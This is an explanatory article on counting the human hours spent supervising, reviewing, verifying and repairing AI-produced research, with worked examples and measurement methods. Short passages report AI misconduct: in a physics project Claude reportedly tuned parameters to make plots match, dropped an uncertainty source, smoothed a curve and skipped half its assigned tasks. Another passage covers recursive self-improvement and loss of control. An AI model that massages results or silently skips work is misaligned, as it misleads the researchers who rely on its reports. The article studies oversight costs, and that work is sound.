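# Accounting for human supervision, review and verification time in AI-produced research

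## What it means to charge human time against AI-produced research

Accounting for human time in AI-produced research means counting the hours people spend on a result produced by an AI system and reporting them as part of its cost. This has become more necessary as the machine's share of the cost has shrunk. According to *The second half of harness design* (2026), the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The price of an hour of a physicist's time has not fallen in the same way, and that time is rarely invoiced.

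A physics paper from the winter of 2025–26 shows how much human time AI-produced research can take, even when the AI drafts it quickly. In *Vibe physics*, an essay on the website of the AI company Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how Anthropic's model Claude carried out a particle physics calculation from text prompts. Claude completed a first pass of the planned work in about two and a half hours, and by the end of the third day it had written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. When Schwartz read the draft, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match, and that in one figure it had dropped a source of uncertainty and smoothed the curve. The paper's central formula was also wrong, and Schwartz needed hours to find the error. Getting the results right took about a week. The essay's closing table lists 270 sessions with Claude,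 110 draft versions and 50 to 60 hours of human oversight.

That is still far less than the three to five months he thinks the work would have taken him alone. But counting only two and a half hours, or even three days, would have given the time it took to produce a paper that was wrong.

### Supervision, review and verification

In this project Claude worked as an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that do research, sets a somewhat narrower test, requiring that the system, not a person, select the next action within at least one stage of the research. An agent can pass that test and still need people before, during and after the stage it runs.

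The work those people do falls into four categories. Supervision is the time they spend specifying a task, prompting, steering and correcting the AI while it works. Review is the time they spend reading and judging the output. Verification is work that establishes whether the result is true, such as re-deriving a proof, rerunning an analysis or repeating an experiment. Repair is the time they spend fixing problems found during review and verification, and it should also be counted. Schwartz's project involved all four, and his account is detailed enough to show where each occurred between the question and the accepted result.

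| Step | Heading for the human time | What Schwartz did |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the question | Supervision | Chose a problem he could check himself; had three AI models draft and merge a plan of 102 tasks |
| The agent's run | Supervision | Pointed out that Claude had skipped half the tasks in the first stage; restarted it after a crash |
| Delivery of a draft | Review | Read the draft and questioned a term that seemed off |
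| Checking | Verification | Walked Claude through the field's standard cross-checks; found terms that all three models had missed |
| Correction | Repair | Told Claude to derive part of the central formula again from first principles |
| Acceptance | Review | Took full responsibility for the paper's content |

Schwartz repeated the cycle of reading, checking and correcting many times, rather than completing each step once in the order of the rows. His 50 to 60 hours are a single total, not broken down by row.

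Review and verification are the most easily confused, since the same person often does both in one sitting. The faulty formula is a good reason to distinguish them. Claude had copied it from a different physical system, but it looked natural, and Schwartz did not spot the error right away, although he is an expert in exactly this kind of theory. Careful reading can find a gap in an argument or contradictory numbers, but a plausible formula from the wrong system may go unnoticed until someone works through the physics.

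The human time needed for verification varies enormously between fields. Mathematics needs the least, at least where a proof exists as computer code. Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, used agents to write a famous proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step, so nobody had to read the roughly 2.8 million lines that resulted. Three engineers still supervised the agents, and mathematicians reviewed the statements of about 90 intermediate results, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its statement but not that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. AI subscriptions and server rentals cost about $25,000, which doesn't include the time of anyone involved.

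Laboratory biology is at the other extreme. *The second half of harness design* cites a project to replicate 193 cancer-biology experiments, in which each replicated paper cost $52,574 on average and took 197 weeks. The original papers were not produced by AI, but verifying an AI-produced claim about tumour cells would require the same kind of bench work.

Some results appear before anyone has finished verifying them. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that its author developed with AI systems in about three days of intensive interaction, then about one more day of repair and consistency checks. When the paper appeared, no human had completed an independent line-by-line re-derivation, and its author labelled it a preliminary proof report. The total of about four days is therefore the time taken to produce a candidate proof, and the time needed for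 an established one was still unknown.

A research team can also design its process to shift hours from one heading to another. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a framework for checking AI-produced results that limits human involvement to four decision points. Before a run, a person states the claims and the conditions for accepting them. At the end, a person accepts or rejects the verdicts, using records that highlight where the tools disagreed. This leaves almost no supervision during the run, but more depends on the final review. The paper acknowledges that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the records will show no sign of a problem, and only someone who knows what the claim meant will notice.

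### Gross and net time saved

Unaided time is the number of human hours the same result would have taken without AI. Gross time saved counts only the work the AI took over. Net time saved subtracts the human work that using the AI required:

net time saved = gross time saved − (supervision + review + verification + repair)

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a thought experiment that fits the formula. An analyst needs 90 minutes to write a one-page brief by hand, with figures from three companies' filings. Given an AI draft, the analyst checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The AI took over all the writing, so the gross saving is 90 minutes and the net saving is 90 − 34 = 56 minutes. A second analyst reads the same draft, likes it and passes it on after 6 minutes, for an apparent net saving of 84 minutes, but both wrong figures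 are still in the brief. An account of hours therefore also needs a count of escaped errors, the ones still present at handover.

Subtracting oversight time still leaves most of the time saved in Schwartz's paper. If a month of full-time work is 160 hours, his estimate of three to five months comes to 480 to 800 hours, and subtracting 50 to 60 hours of oversight leaves a net saving of roughly 420 to 750 hours. The oversight total is more certain than the estimate in months, which is his guess about a project he never did.

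In other work, subtracting human time removes nearly all of the speed-up. OpenAI announced that AI models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, about 100 times faster than industry experts, comparing the model's running time with the expert's working time. Lijo compares this with the GDPval paper's own estimate, which includes the time an expert spends reviewing GPT-5's output and redoing the task if the output fails. That speed-up is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. GDPval tasks are not research projects, and GPT-5 is a 2025 model, but the same arithmetic applies to research. When checking takes a large part of the time the task itself would take, a faster model barely changes the net speed-up.

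The gross figure for time saved also needs care, because it is easy to credit an AI with work it did not do. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a literature search that returns 10 to 50 references in ten minutes. The AI has done the preselection but not the reading, so the hours that a literature review normally takes cannot all count as saved.

Several groups report that the balance between the two halves of the formula has already shifted. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, names verification as a principal bottleneck, since plausible arguments had become much easier to produce than confidence in every step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same pressure in software, where writing code and running experiments now "costs almost nothing in human time" and human code review has become a new bottleneck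 inside the company. If that holds for research generally, the gross saving will become less informative each year, and most of the information will be in the human time subtracted from it.

### Two uses of the account

People account for human time for two purposes, which call for different figures. One is to find out whether AI saves researchers time, which means comparing the human hours a result took with AI to the hours it would take without it. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) makes this comparison. Its AI-assisted hours include reviewing generated code, fixing errors and prompting the agent again, and they come to between a sixth and a quarter of the manual estimate, with about $34 in model fees. The manual estimate is the weak part of the comparison, because the same researchers who ran the AI-assisted work based it on their memory of how long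 similar jobs had taken. They treat the result as an order of magnitude, not a measured speed-up.

The other purpose is to find out how far AI research still depends on people. The measure for this is human hours per valid result, tracked over time. It counts all the human hours spent on a body of AI-assisted work, including failed attempts. It doesn't require an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, which is the least reliable number in the account, but it does require deciding which results are valid. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested an early system for writing whole papers. They obtained seven manuscripts for $42 in model fees and 25 hours of human work, not counting set-up, or about 3.5 hours per manuscript. However, four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers, and dividing by the remaining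 three gives more than eight hours each. Beel and colleagues expected reputable conferences and journals to reject such manuscripts, so by that standard the 25 hours may have produced no valid results.

AI can save a lot of human time and still depend heavily on people. Schwartz's project saved perhaps nine-tenths of his hours, but the paper would have been wrong without the tenth he still put in. An agent can also work independently and save almost no time, as when it needs no help with a task a person could do in five minutes.

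The amount of work agents do also cannot substitute for either figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, but an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent produces. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI has since said that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. These rates help show how often agents depend on people, but they don't measure how long people spent on the work, including checking it after an agent had finished.

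How much AI research still depends on people matters especially to those who want to slow or pause AI development once AI can do that research alone. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic expects that computing power would then set the pace of progress, and warns that faults in the behaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. The company favours having the option of a coordinated pause, and notes that a credible one must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. "AI can do AI research alone" is too vague a trigger to adjudicate. An outsider could at least ask to see whether the number of human hours per valid result is falling towards zero at the leading laboratories, although it would also fall if people merely stopped checking.

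Both purposes require most of the same work, and the order matters. The first step is to choose the unit, since nobody can divide hours by a result they have not defined. The second is to record the hours, preferably as people work rather than from memory. The third, for accounts that need it, is to estimate the unaided time. The last is to count the escaped errors, which is possible only after the people doing the work have declared it finished. Computing the figures from these inputs takes a few minutes, but interpreting them takes longer, because a fall in human hours can mean that the agents got better, the problems got easier or the checking became less thorough.

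## Deciding what counts as a result and which human hours to charge to it

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 families of problems. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) notes that the manuscripts had reached different stages of verification and that some have since needed revision or withdrawal. Someone who knew the total human hours spent on this release would get a different figure for hours per result depending on whether they counted manuscripts, problem families or fully verified results.

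### The unit and its test

A unit needs a test that separates valid results from the rest. A group should write the test down before the work starts, because otherwise it can pick one that its results happen to pass.

| Unit | A reasonable test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Independent referees accept it | Referees miss errors, and other referees might have decided differently |
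| Proved theorem | A proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof, and a mathematician confirms the statement | The theorem may be old or of no interest |
| Confirmed finding | The effect appears again in new data or a repeated experiment | The repeat may share a flaw with the original |
| Merged code change | Maintainers merge it and keep it for a set period | Nobody may need the change |

Papers are the easiest of these to count, but a finished manuscript may not contain a sound result. According to Ding and colleagues, it may compare its method with a weak rival, cite a source that doesn't exist, or report the best outcome from many attempts. Outsiders often can't apply a stricter test. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

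Acceptance by a journal or conference is a stricter test than having a manuscript, but it has become less informative, at least at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a model to five years of the conference's public first-round ratings. They defined a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgements have in common, and simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average rating. With ratings as noisy as those for ICLR 2027, 41% of the accepted papers were not in the top 32% by quality. When they reran the simulation with new reviewers, 47% of the accepted papers got in again, compared with 56% for 2023 and the 32% expected from random selection. These figures leave out the discussion between authors and reviewers after the first round, which may correct some mistakes.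 Even so, a small group's reported human hours per accepted paper could vary widely depending on which reviewers it happened to get.

A group can also halve its hours per paper by splitting one piece of work into two papers. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) suggests counting claims, such as headline results or theorem statements, instead of papers when estimating how much there is to check. That makes splitting less rewarding, although people still have to agree on where one claim ends and the next begins.

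### Which hours to include

The hours run from the first preparation for the work until each candidate has passed or failed the test. They include setup (preparing data, building tools and learning to use the system), supervision (specifying and steering), review, verification and repair. Whether they also include writing up depends on the unit, because a paper needs it but a confirmed finding may need only a note in the group's records.

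Timesheets that predate AI are likely to omit some of this work. Irfan, Srivastava and Swami compared traditional and AI-assisted work in health economics in *Mapping Human Effort Displacement in AI-Assisted HEOR Workflows*. AI cut the time for tasks such as data extraction and first drafts by about 40–60%, but writing and revising prompts took about 15% of all working time. People also spent more time on validation, on resolving contradictions and on records that would let an outside assessor trace each figure. The three work for a consultancy and report no sample size, so their percentages are only a rough guide, but any group could look for these new kinds of work in its own projects.

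Noting who did the work also helps. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that an expert may assess a claim in minutes when a novice would need days. If a laboratory moves its checking from doctoral students to senior staff, its hours per result may fall even though the AI is no better and the checking costs as much as before.

Set-up hours for a single batch of work go into that batch's total. Usually, though, set-up is shared, and if the same tools serve several batches, the group should divide the hours in proportion to the number of candidates each batch produced. It should count only batches it has actually run, because assuming that the tools will be reused a hundred times would reduce each batch's share to almost nothing. Equipment and training that the group would have needed without AI belong in both sides of the comparison or in neither.

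Hours spent on failed attempts belong in the total because nobody knows beforehand which candidates will fail, so people have to specify, steer and review all of them to find the valid ones. Leaving out the failures would also create a bad incentive, because a group could generate hundreds of poor candidates, spend weeks rejecting them and report only the hours spent on the few that survived.

### A worked example

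In this invented example, a research group asks an agent for 20 candidate findings. Setup takes 20 human hours. Each candidate then takes 1 hour to specify, 0.5 hours to steer and 2 hours to review, including the checks that decide whether it is valid. Five candidates prove valid, a yield of 25%, and each of those needs 4 hours of repair.

| Activity | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Once for the batch | 20 |
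| Specifying | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| Steering | 20 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Reviewing | 20 × 2 | 40 |
| Repairing | 5 × 4 | 20 |
| Total | | 110 |

Dividing 110 hours by five valid findings gives 22 human hours per result. If the group counted only the successes and left out the set-up, it would get 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 4 = 7.5 hours. Of the missing 14.5 hours per result, 4 come from set-up and 10.5 from the 15 failures, which took 3.5 hours each, or 52.5 hours in all.

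If a person working without AI would need 40 hours for each finding, the speed-up is 40 ÷ 22, or about 1.8 times. The incomplete count gives 40 ÷ 7.5, or about 5.3 times. The group saved 200 − 110 = 90 hours on the whole batch, while the incomplete count gives a saving of 162.5 hours. The 40 unaided hours should include preparation and dead ends, since people working without AI also have ideas that fail.

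Reusing the set-up makes only a modest difference. If it served a second batch of 20 candidates, the first batch would account for 10 set-up hours instead of 20, and the time per result would fall from 22 hours to 20. A lower yield matters far more. With two valid findings instead of five, the total would be 98 hours, or 49 per result, and the group would have done better without the AI. The incomplete count would still give 7.5 hours. Reviewing already takes the most time, and any increase in it would cut the saving further.

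### Hours spent by outsiders

Everyone in the example works for the group that wants the result. Once the group sends its work to a journal or conference, referees spend time on it too, usually without pay. Much of this work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

Several researchers have estimated refereeing time by multiplying the number of reviews by an assumed time per review. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) did this for the world's journals in *A billion-dollar donation*. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) gives an estimate for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and Arbuzov and colleagues give one for the first round of another, ICLR 2027.

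| Estimate | Reviews | Assumed hours per review | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aczel and colleagues, journals in 2020 | 21.8 million | 6 | 131 million |
| *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, NeurIPS 2026 | 92,127 | 2 | 184,254 |
| Arbuzov and colleagues, ICLR 2027 | 125,048 | 3 | About 375,000 |

At 2,000 hours a year, the journal total comes to about 65,000 working years and the ICLR total to 188. The time per review is the weakest input. Aczel and colleagues chose six hours after finding surveys that gave self-reported times of between 5 and 8.5 hours. The number of journal reviews is also an estimate, which assumes three reviews for each published article and two for each article rejected after review.

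Dividing these totals by the number of published papers gives the referee hours per published paper, with the hours spent on rejected papers charged to the accepted ones as in the worked example. Aczel and colleagues start from 4.7 million published articles, so their total is about 28 referee hours per article. ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers with public ratings. If it accepts 32% of them, as it did in 2024 and 2025, its first round will have taken about 29 hours per accepted paper. The close match is partly luck, since the two estimates assume different acceptance rates and different times per review. Both figures are higher than the 22 hours that the invented group spent on each finding, so leaving out referees could omit more than half of the human time.

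Whether to charge referees' hours depends on the purpose of the account. If the aim is to find out whether AI saves time, these hours mostly cancel out, because a paper written without AI would also have been refereed. They no longer cancel out if AI-produced papers need more refereeing than others. If the aim is to find out how far AI research still depends on people, referees' hours count in full, because a result that a referee had to correct depended on a person. Recording outsiders' hours, including referees', on a separate line lets the same account serve both purposes.

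Conferences are already struggling with the volume of submissions. Verma reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier, and that its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. The number of reviewed papers at ICLR rose by 115% between 2026 and 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues mention AI writing tools as a common explanation, but their data include no test of it.

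STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its policies for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the changes to generative AI, which has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. STOC's public list shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members, and most papers need more than one reader.

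The new rules limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and STOC requires every listed author to be human. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. For each paper, an author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* state that a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and that reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

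The organisers describe the rules as experiments. Some of the rules move work from referees back to authors. Referees don't have to watch the talks or work out the central ideas of a badly explained paper, which the committee may reject for that reason. Authors now have to spend time preparing an explanation, and that time belongs under writing up in an account of human hours.

### Hours put off until later

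A group can also lower its count of human hours by putting off some of the checking. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term verification debt for validation work that someone still has to do before others can rely on a claim, method or result. The debt begins when someone uses the unchecked result in a later claim or decision, not when the checking is delayed. The result may well be true, but the later work has an incomplete basis until someone checks that result.

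Suppose the group in the example had put off the two-hour review of one candidate. As long as the candidate stayed on a list of unchecked ideas, the group would have unfinished work but no verification debt. If the group then designed its next experiment around that candidate, the two hours would become debt. If the finding proved false, the group would also have to reconsider the experiment and could spend much more than two hours in total.

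To control this, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose decision gates, points at which research stops until someone has examined the claims that the next stage depends on. They also propose a map of the project that records where each claim came from, what it depends on and who has checked it. In their simplest example, a researcher's claim rests on an assumption supplied by an AI, and someone has checked both. The AI then proposes a second claim, which is scheduled for testing. The gate stays closed until the test is done. If the test fails, everything that depends on the second claim goes back to review.

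A project can also pass a gate if an accountable person explicitly accepts the remaining debt. This is sensible, since research would stop if people had to verify everything first, but it lets a project move ahead with unfinished checking. An account should therefore list the hours still needed for that checking separately. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest tracking how many unchecked items there are, how old they are, how serious an error in each would be, how much depends on them and how long they take to resolve. Resolution time is the easiest of these to add to an account of hours, although it can only be an estimate until someone has done the checking.

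Celik and Al-Hashimi propose the scheme but have not yet tested it. They acknowledge that a tick against a claim may hide a superficial check, and that keeping the map takes time, which a group should also record. They also warn that debt passes to referees when authors submit work they haven't checked. Referees have less time than the authors and know less about how the work was done, so the same check may take them longer, or they may not do it at all. An author's low total can therefore mean that referees did the checking or that nobody did.

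### Time spent understanding a result

Some of the human time goes into understanding what the AI has found, and mathematicians disagree about whether that time should be counted against the result. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They write that the solution of a famous problem used to be followed by a long period of talks, discussion and simplification, and ideally by a textbook account that students could follow. AI solutions, they say, often appear in a rush, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work.

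If the medallists are right, reducing human hours per result to zero would be no achievement if nobody understood the results. Some of the hours that AI saves may also have been worth spending. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he learned what happens when you repeatedly take the differences between successive terms of a sequence, and he understood the subject much better when he met it again later. Someone who spends two hours reviewing and rejecting an AI's failed attempt probably learns less.

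Gowers agrees with much of the statement, but not with its ranking of the two goals. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means, while others mainly want to understand and see solving problems as the means. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, so they can also build on machine-made proofs that a computer has checked. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding, but objects that universities and journals have themselves long rewarded producing papers.

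An account can serve people on either side if it separates two kinds of work. Studying an argument to find out whether it is true is verification, and the group should charge it in full. Simplifying a proof already known to be correct, teaching it or connecting it to other ideas can go on a separate line. Readers who only want to know how many human hours it took to establish a true statement can ignore that line, and those who agree with the medallists can treat it as part of what the research produced. The division will often be approximate, because when no computer can check a proof, people usually verify it by coming to understand it.

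Another option is to include understanding in the unit being counted. STOC's video rule comes close to this, since a correct proof may no longer be enough if its authors can't explain it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have arrived at an idea. He concedes that no test can validate such explanations the way Lean can check a proof, so they are hard to count. One of his examples is *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a reference book that Gowers edited. Gowers has estimated that it took half his working time for about five years, which is about 5,000 hours if a full working year is 2,000 hours. An account that counts only new theorems would show no output for those hours.

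## Recording the hours people spend on AI-produced work

Schwartz's 50 to 60 hours cover both prompting Claude and checking its physics. To separate the two, a group has to record hours while people work. There are five common ways to do this.

| Instrument | What it captures | What it misses | Cost | How its errors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timesheet or diary | All kinds of work, including checks away from the computer | Short interruptions and anything people forget | A few minutes a day per person | Totals differ from recordings or logs |
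| Labelled screen recording | What a person did from moment to moment | Work on paper, in conversation or in a laboratory | High, because someone has to watch and label the video | Two people label the same clip differently |
| Session log | Exact times of prompts, approvals and other actions | Reading and checking between or after those actions | Very little once it is running | Long gaps, or days with more than 24 hours |
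| AI classifier that reads transcripts | Estimated times for thousands of sessions | Everything outside the transcript | Model fees, plus timed work to test it against | Estimates differ from the timed work |
| Survey | Impressions of any kind of work, from many people | Actual hours | Low for each person | Answers contradict each other |

Diaries and recordings miss different things, so it helps to use both. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) labelled about 66 hours of screen recordings from controlled sessions and also collected participants' lists of what they did on ordinary workdays, which added 445 tasks. A second method can also expose errors in the first. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared developers' self-reported times with their screen recordings in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on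 Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It excluded tasks where the two differed by more than 20%. After this and other exclusions, 74 of the 128 labelled recordings remained.

### Labelling what people do from moment to moment

The method of labelling AI-assisted work in fine detail goes back to *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied programmers using GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a person typed. Its log recorded when a suggestion appeared and whether the programmer accepted it, but not what the programmer was doing between those events. The researchers therefore split each session into segments at the logged events and asked the programmers to label what they were doing in each one.

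Twenty-one programmers each worked on a set task for up to about 20 minutes. Immediately afterwards, they watched their own screen recordings and gave every segment one of 12 labels, such as writing new code, writing a prompt, waiting for a suggestion or checking one. They produced 3,137 labels in all. The method is slow, taking about an hour of each participant's time for an average of 12 minutes of coding.

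Checking Copilot's suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. All Copilot-specific activities, including writing prompts, waiting for suggestions and editing them, took 51.5%.

Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers often accepted a suggestion first and checked it later. For those suggestions, checking time averaged 3.25 seconds before acceptance and 15.21 seconds when they included the later checking. A log that stopped at acceptance would have missed nearly four-fifths of the checking time. A research group can miss checking time in the same way if it stops recording when someone accepts a draft.

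Because the programmers labelled their own sessions, they could report what they had been thinking about, which an observer can only guess. But two people might use the same label differently, and a segment could have only one label even if the programmer had done two things. Participants couldn't label 6.5% of the session time, mostly because the video was unclear, and the researchers left that time out. The 22.4% comes from short exercises with an autocomplete tool, so it isn't a good estimate of how much checking agents' work needs.

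Later researchers have kept the approach and changed the labels or added other measurements. *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants* (2025) proposes combining the same self-labelling with physiological data. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), Tang and colleagues used eye tracking and editor logs to study how developers check and repair generated code. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) studied programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud. They spent 11.73 minutes of an average 61-minute session reviewing the AI's responses and 7.51 minutes preparing and writing prompts.

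Agents made the labelling harder, because a person watching an agent work may be checking it or merely waiting. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) suggests that agents probably require more checking than autocomplete does, but its study design didn't allow a precise measurement. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) use 14 labels to cover the whole session, with separate labels for monitoring an agent while it runs and reviewing what it has produced. To test the labels, two researchers independently coded a fifth of the video, and their agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

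Qiao and colleagues also distinguish asking an agent to check its work from checking it oneself. Among their ten developers, the groups that most often asked the agent to check spent the least time on their own tests. This sample is too small to establish a general pattern, but the distinction matters when recording hours because typing "please verify this" is a few seconds of supervision, and the agent's checks that follow are not human verification.

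### Estimating hours from transcripts

An AI model can read far more sessions than people could label. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to read 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and estimate how long a competent professional would have needed for each task without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%.

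Claude guessed how many minutes the user spent from the text of the conversation. It was instructed to allow for reading, thinking and reviewing, and for running code elsewhere if that was directly relevant. However, the transcript usually doesn't show whether a user looked up the cited papers, repeated a calculation or asked a colleague. Anthropic calls this missing time, which includes time spent validating Claude's work, the most notable limitation of the analysis.

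Counting the time users spend checking answers outside the chat could change the estimated saving a lot. An 80% saving on a 90-minute task leaves 18 minutes. If the user then spent 30 minutes checking the answer outside the chat, the task would take 48 minutes and the saving would be 47%.

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Using only each task's title and description, Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own estimates did, with a correlation of 0.44 against their 0.50. The test did not measure how well Claude can judge the time people spend working with it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later cut its productivity forecasts roughly in half after analysing how often Claude failed at its tasks.

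METR (2026) measured human time from timestamps. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which a person had typed at least one message to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Another AI model estimated how long the successful work would have taken without AI.

| | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 100,000 Claude.ai conversations | 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff in January 2026 |
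| Human time with AI | Claude's guess from the text | Ten-minute windows with a typed message |
| Time without AI | Claude's estimate | GPT-5's estimate from a shortened transcript |
| Estimates tested against | 1,000 software tasks with recorded times | 34 estimates by METR staff |
| Result | 80% less time, or five times as fast | About 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person |

METR treats its figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because staff used Claude for some work they would otherwise have skipped. The research group Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its AI-judged estimate for engineers working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

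METR's windows are better evidence of the hours people spend than a guess, and they include time spent on failed attempts, but they are still crude. They may record no time for someone who reads a draft for 50 minutes without typing, and they record a full hour for someone who types one short approval in every window, even if that person spent most of the hour answering email.

### Asking people in a survey

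Surveys can reveal work that no tool records. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69% of participants thought they spent less time overall on six development tasks. The average answer showed a reduction for every task except reviewing, and one participant described spending more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. A group can use such answers to decide which hours to start recording, but not to measure those hours.

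The wording of a question can change the answer considerably. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

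METR also looked for contradictions between answers. By far the most common was that a person's activities added up to at least one and a half times their available working time. METR removed the ten worst of 359 responses. Even consistent answers may be wrong, since developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI had affected their speed.

A laboratory needs to be especially careful when it relies on a survey for a safety decision. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. As part of its evidence, it reported that none of the 16 technical staff it surveyed believed better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The same staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, a range far too wide to convert into hours.

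METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) treats the survey's small sample as a minor weakness and its answer options as a significant one. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. The survey also asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low estimate.

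Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify. One never directly answered the question, and METR points out that Anthropic counted the missing response as negative. METR also doubts that people can give well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work, especially when they have hardly used the model.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this conclusion on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, an option for very low probabilities and a description of how long each person had used the model. A survey about hours would benefit from the same changes. It should also ask about a particular recent day, since people are more likely to remember what they did yesterday than how AI has changed their work in general.

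### Rules for awkward cases

Whichever instrument a group uses, one person's recorded hours must never add up to more than the elapsed time. This is easy to get wrong when several agents run at once.

Suppose a researcher works from 9:00 to 10:00 with four agents, each on a different candidate finding. Each agent's log shows a one-hour session with the researcher, so adding up the logs gives 240 minutes of the researcher's time, when the researcher spent only 60. If the four tasks would have taken 300 minutes without AI, the researcher saved 240 minutes and worked five times as fast. Using the total from the logs would give a saving of only 60 minutes and a speed-up of 1.25 times.

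The error would also hide progress. If the researcher previously needed an hour for each candidate, using one agent at a time, the time per candidate has fallen from 60 minutes to 15, but the incorrect record still shows 60.

To divide the hour, the researcher can note roughly how long each candidate took, or assign 15 minutes to each if that is too much work. The total for the batch is the same either way. METR's transcript analysis likewise counted each ten-minute window once, even if a person was active in several sessions. This rule probably mattered most for the employee with the largest estimated saving, who averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

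People's hours do add up. If three people spend an hour discussing one agent's output, they have spent three hours.

Waiting is harder to classify. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) had developers time their own tasks, and some found this difficult because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. Lijo includes waiting in the worker's time. That makes sense if the person stays with the task and can do nothing else useful. If they switch to another task, the time belongs to that task. Waiting should have its own heading, because a faster model may eliminate it without reducing checking time.

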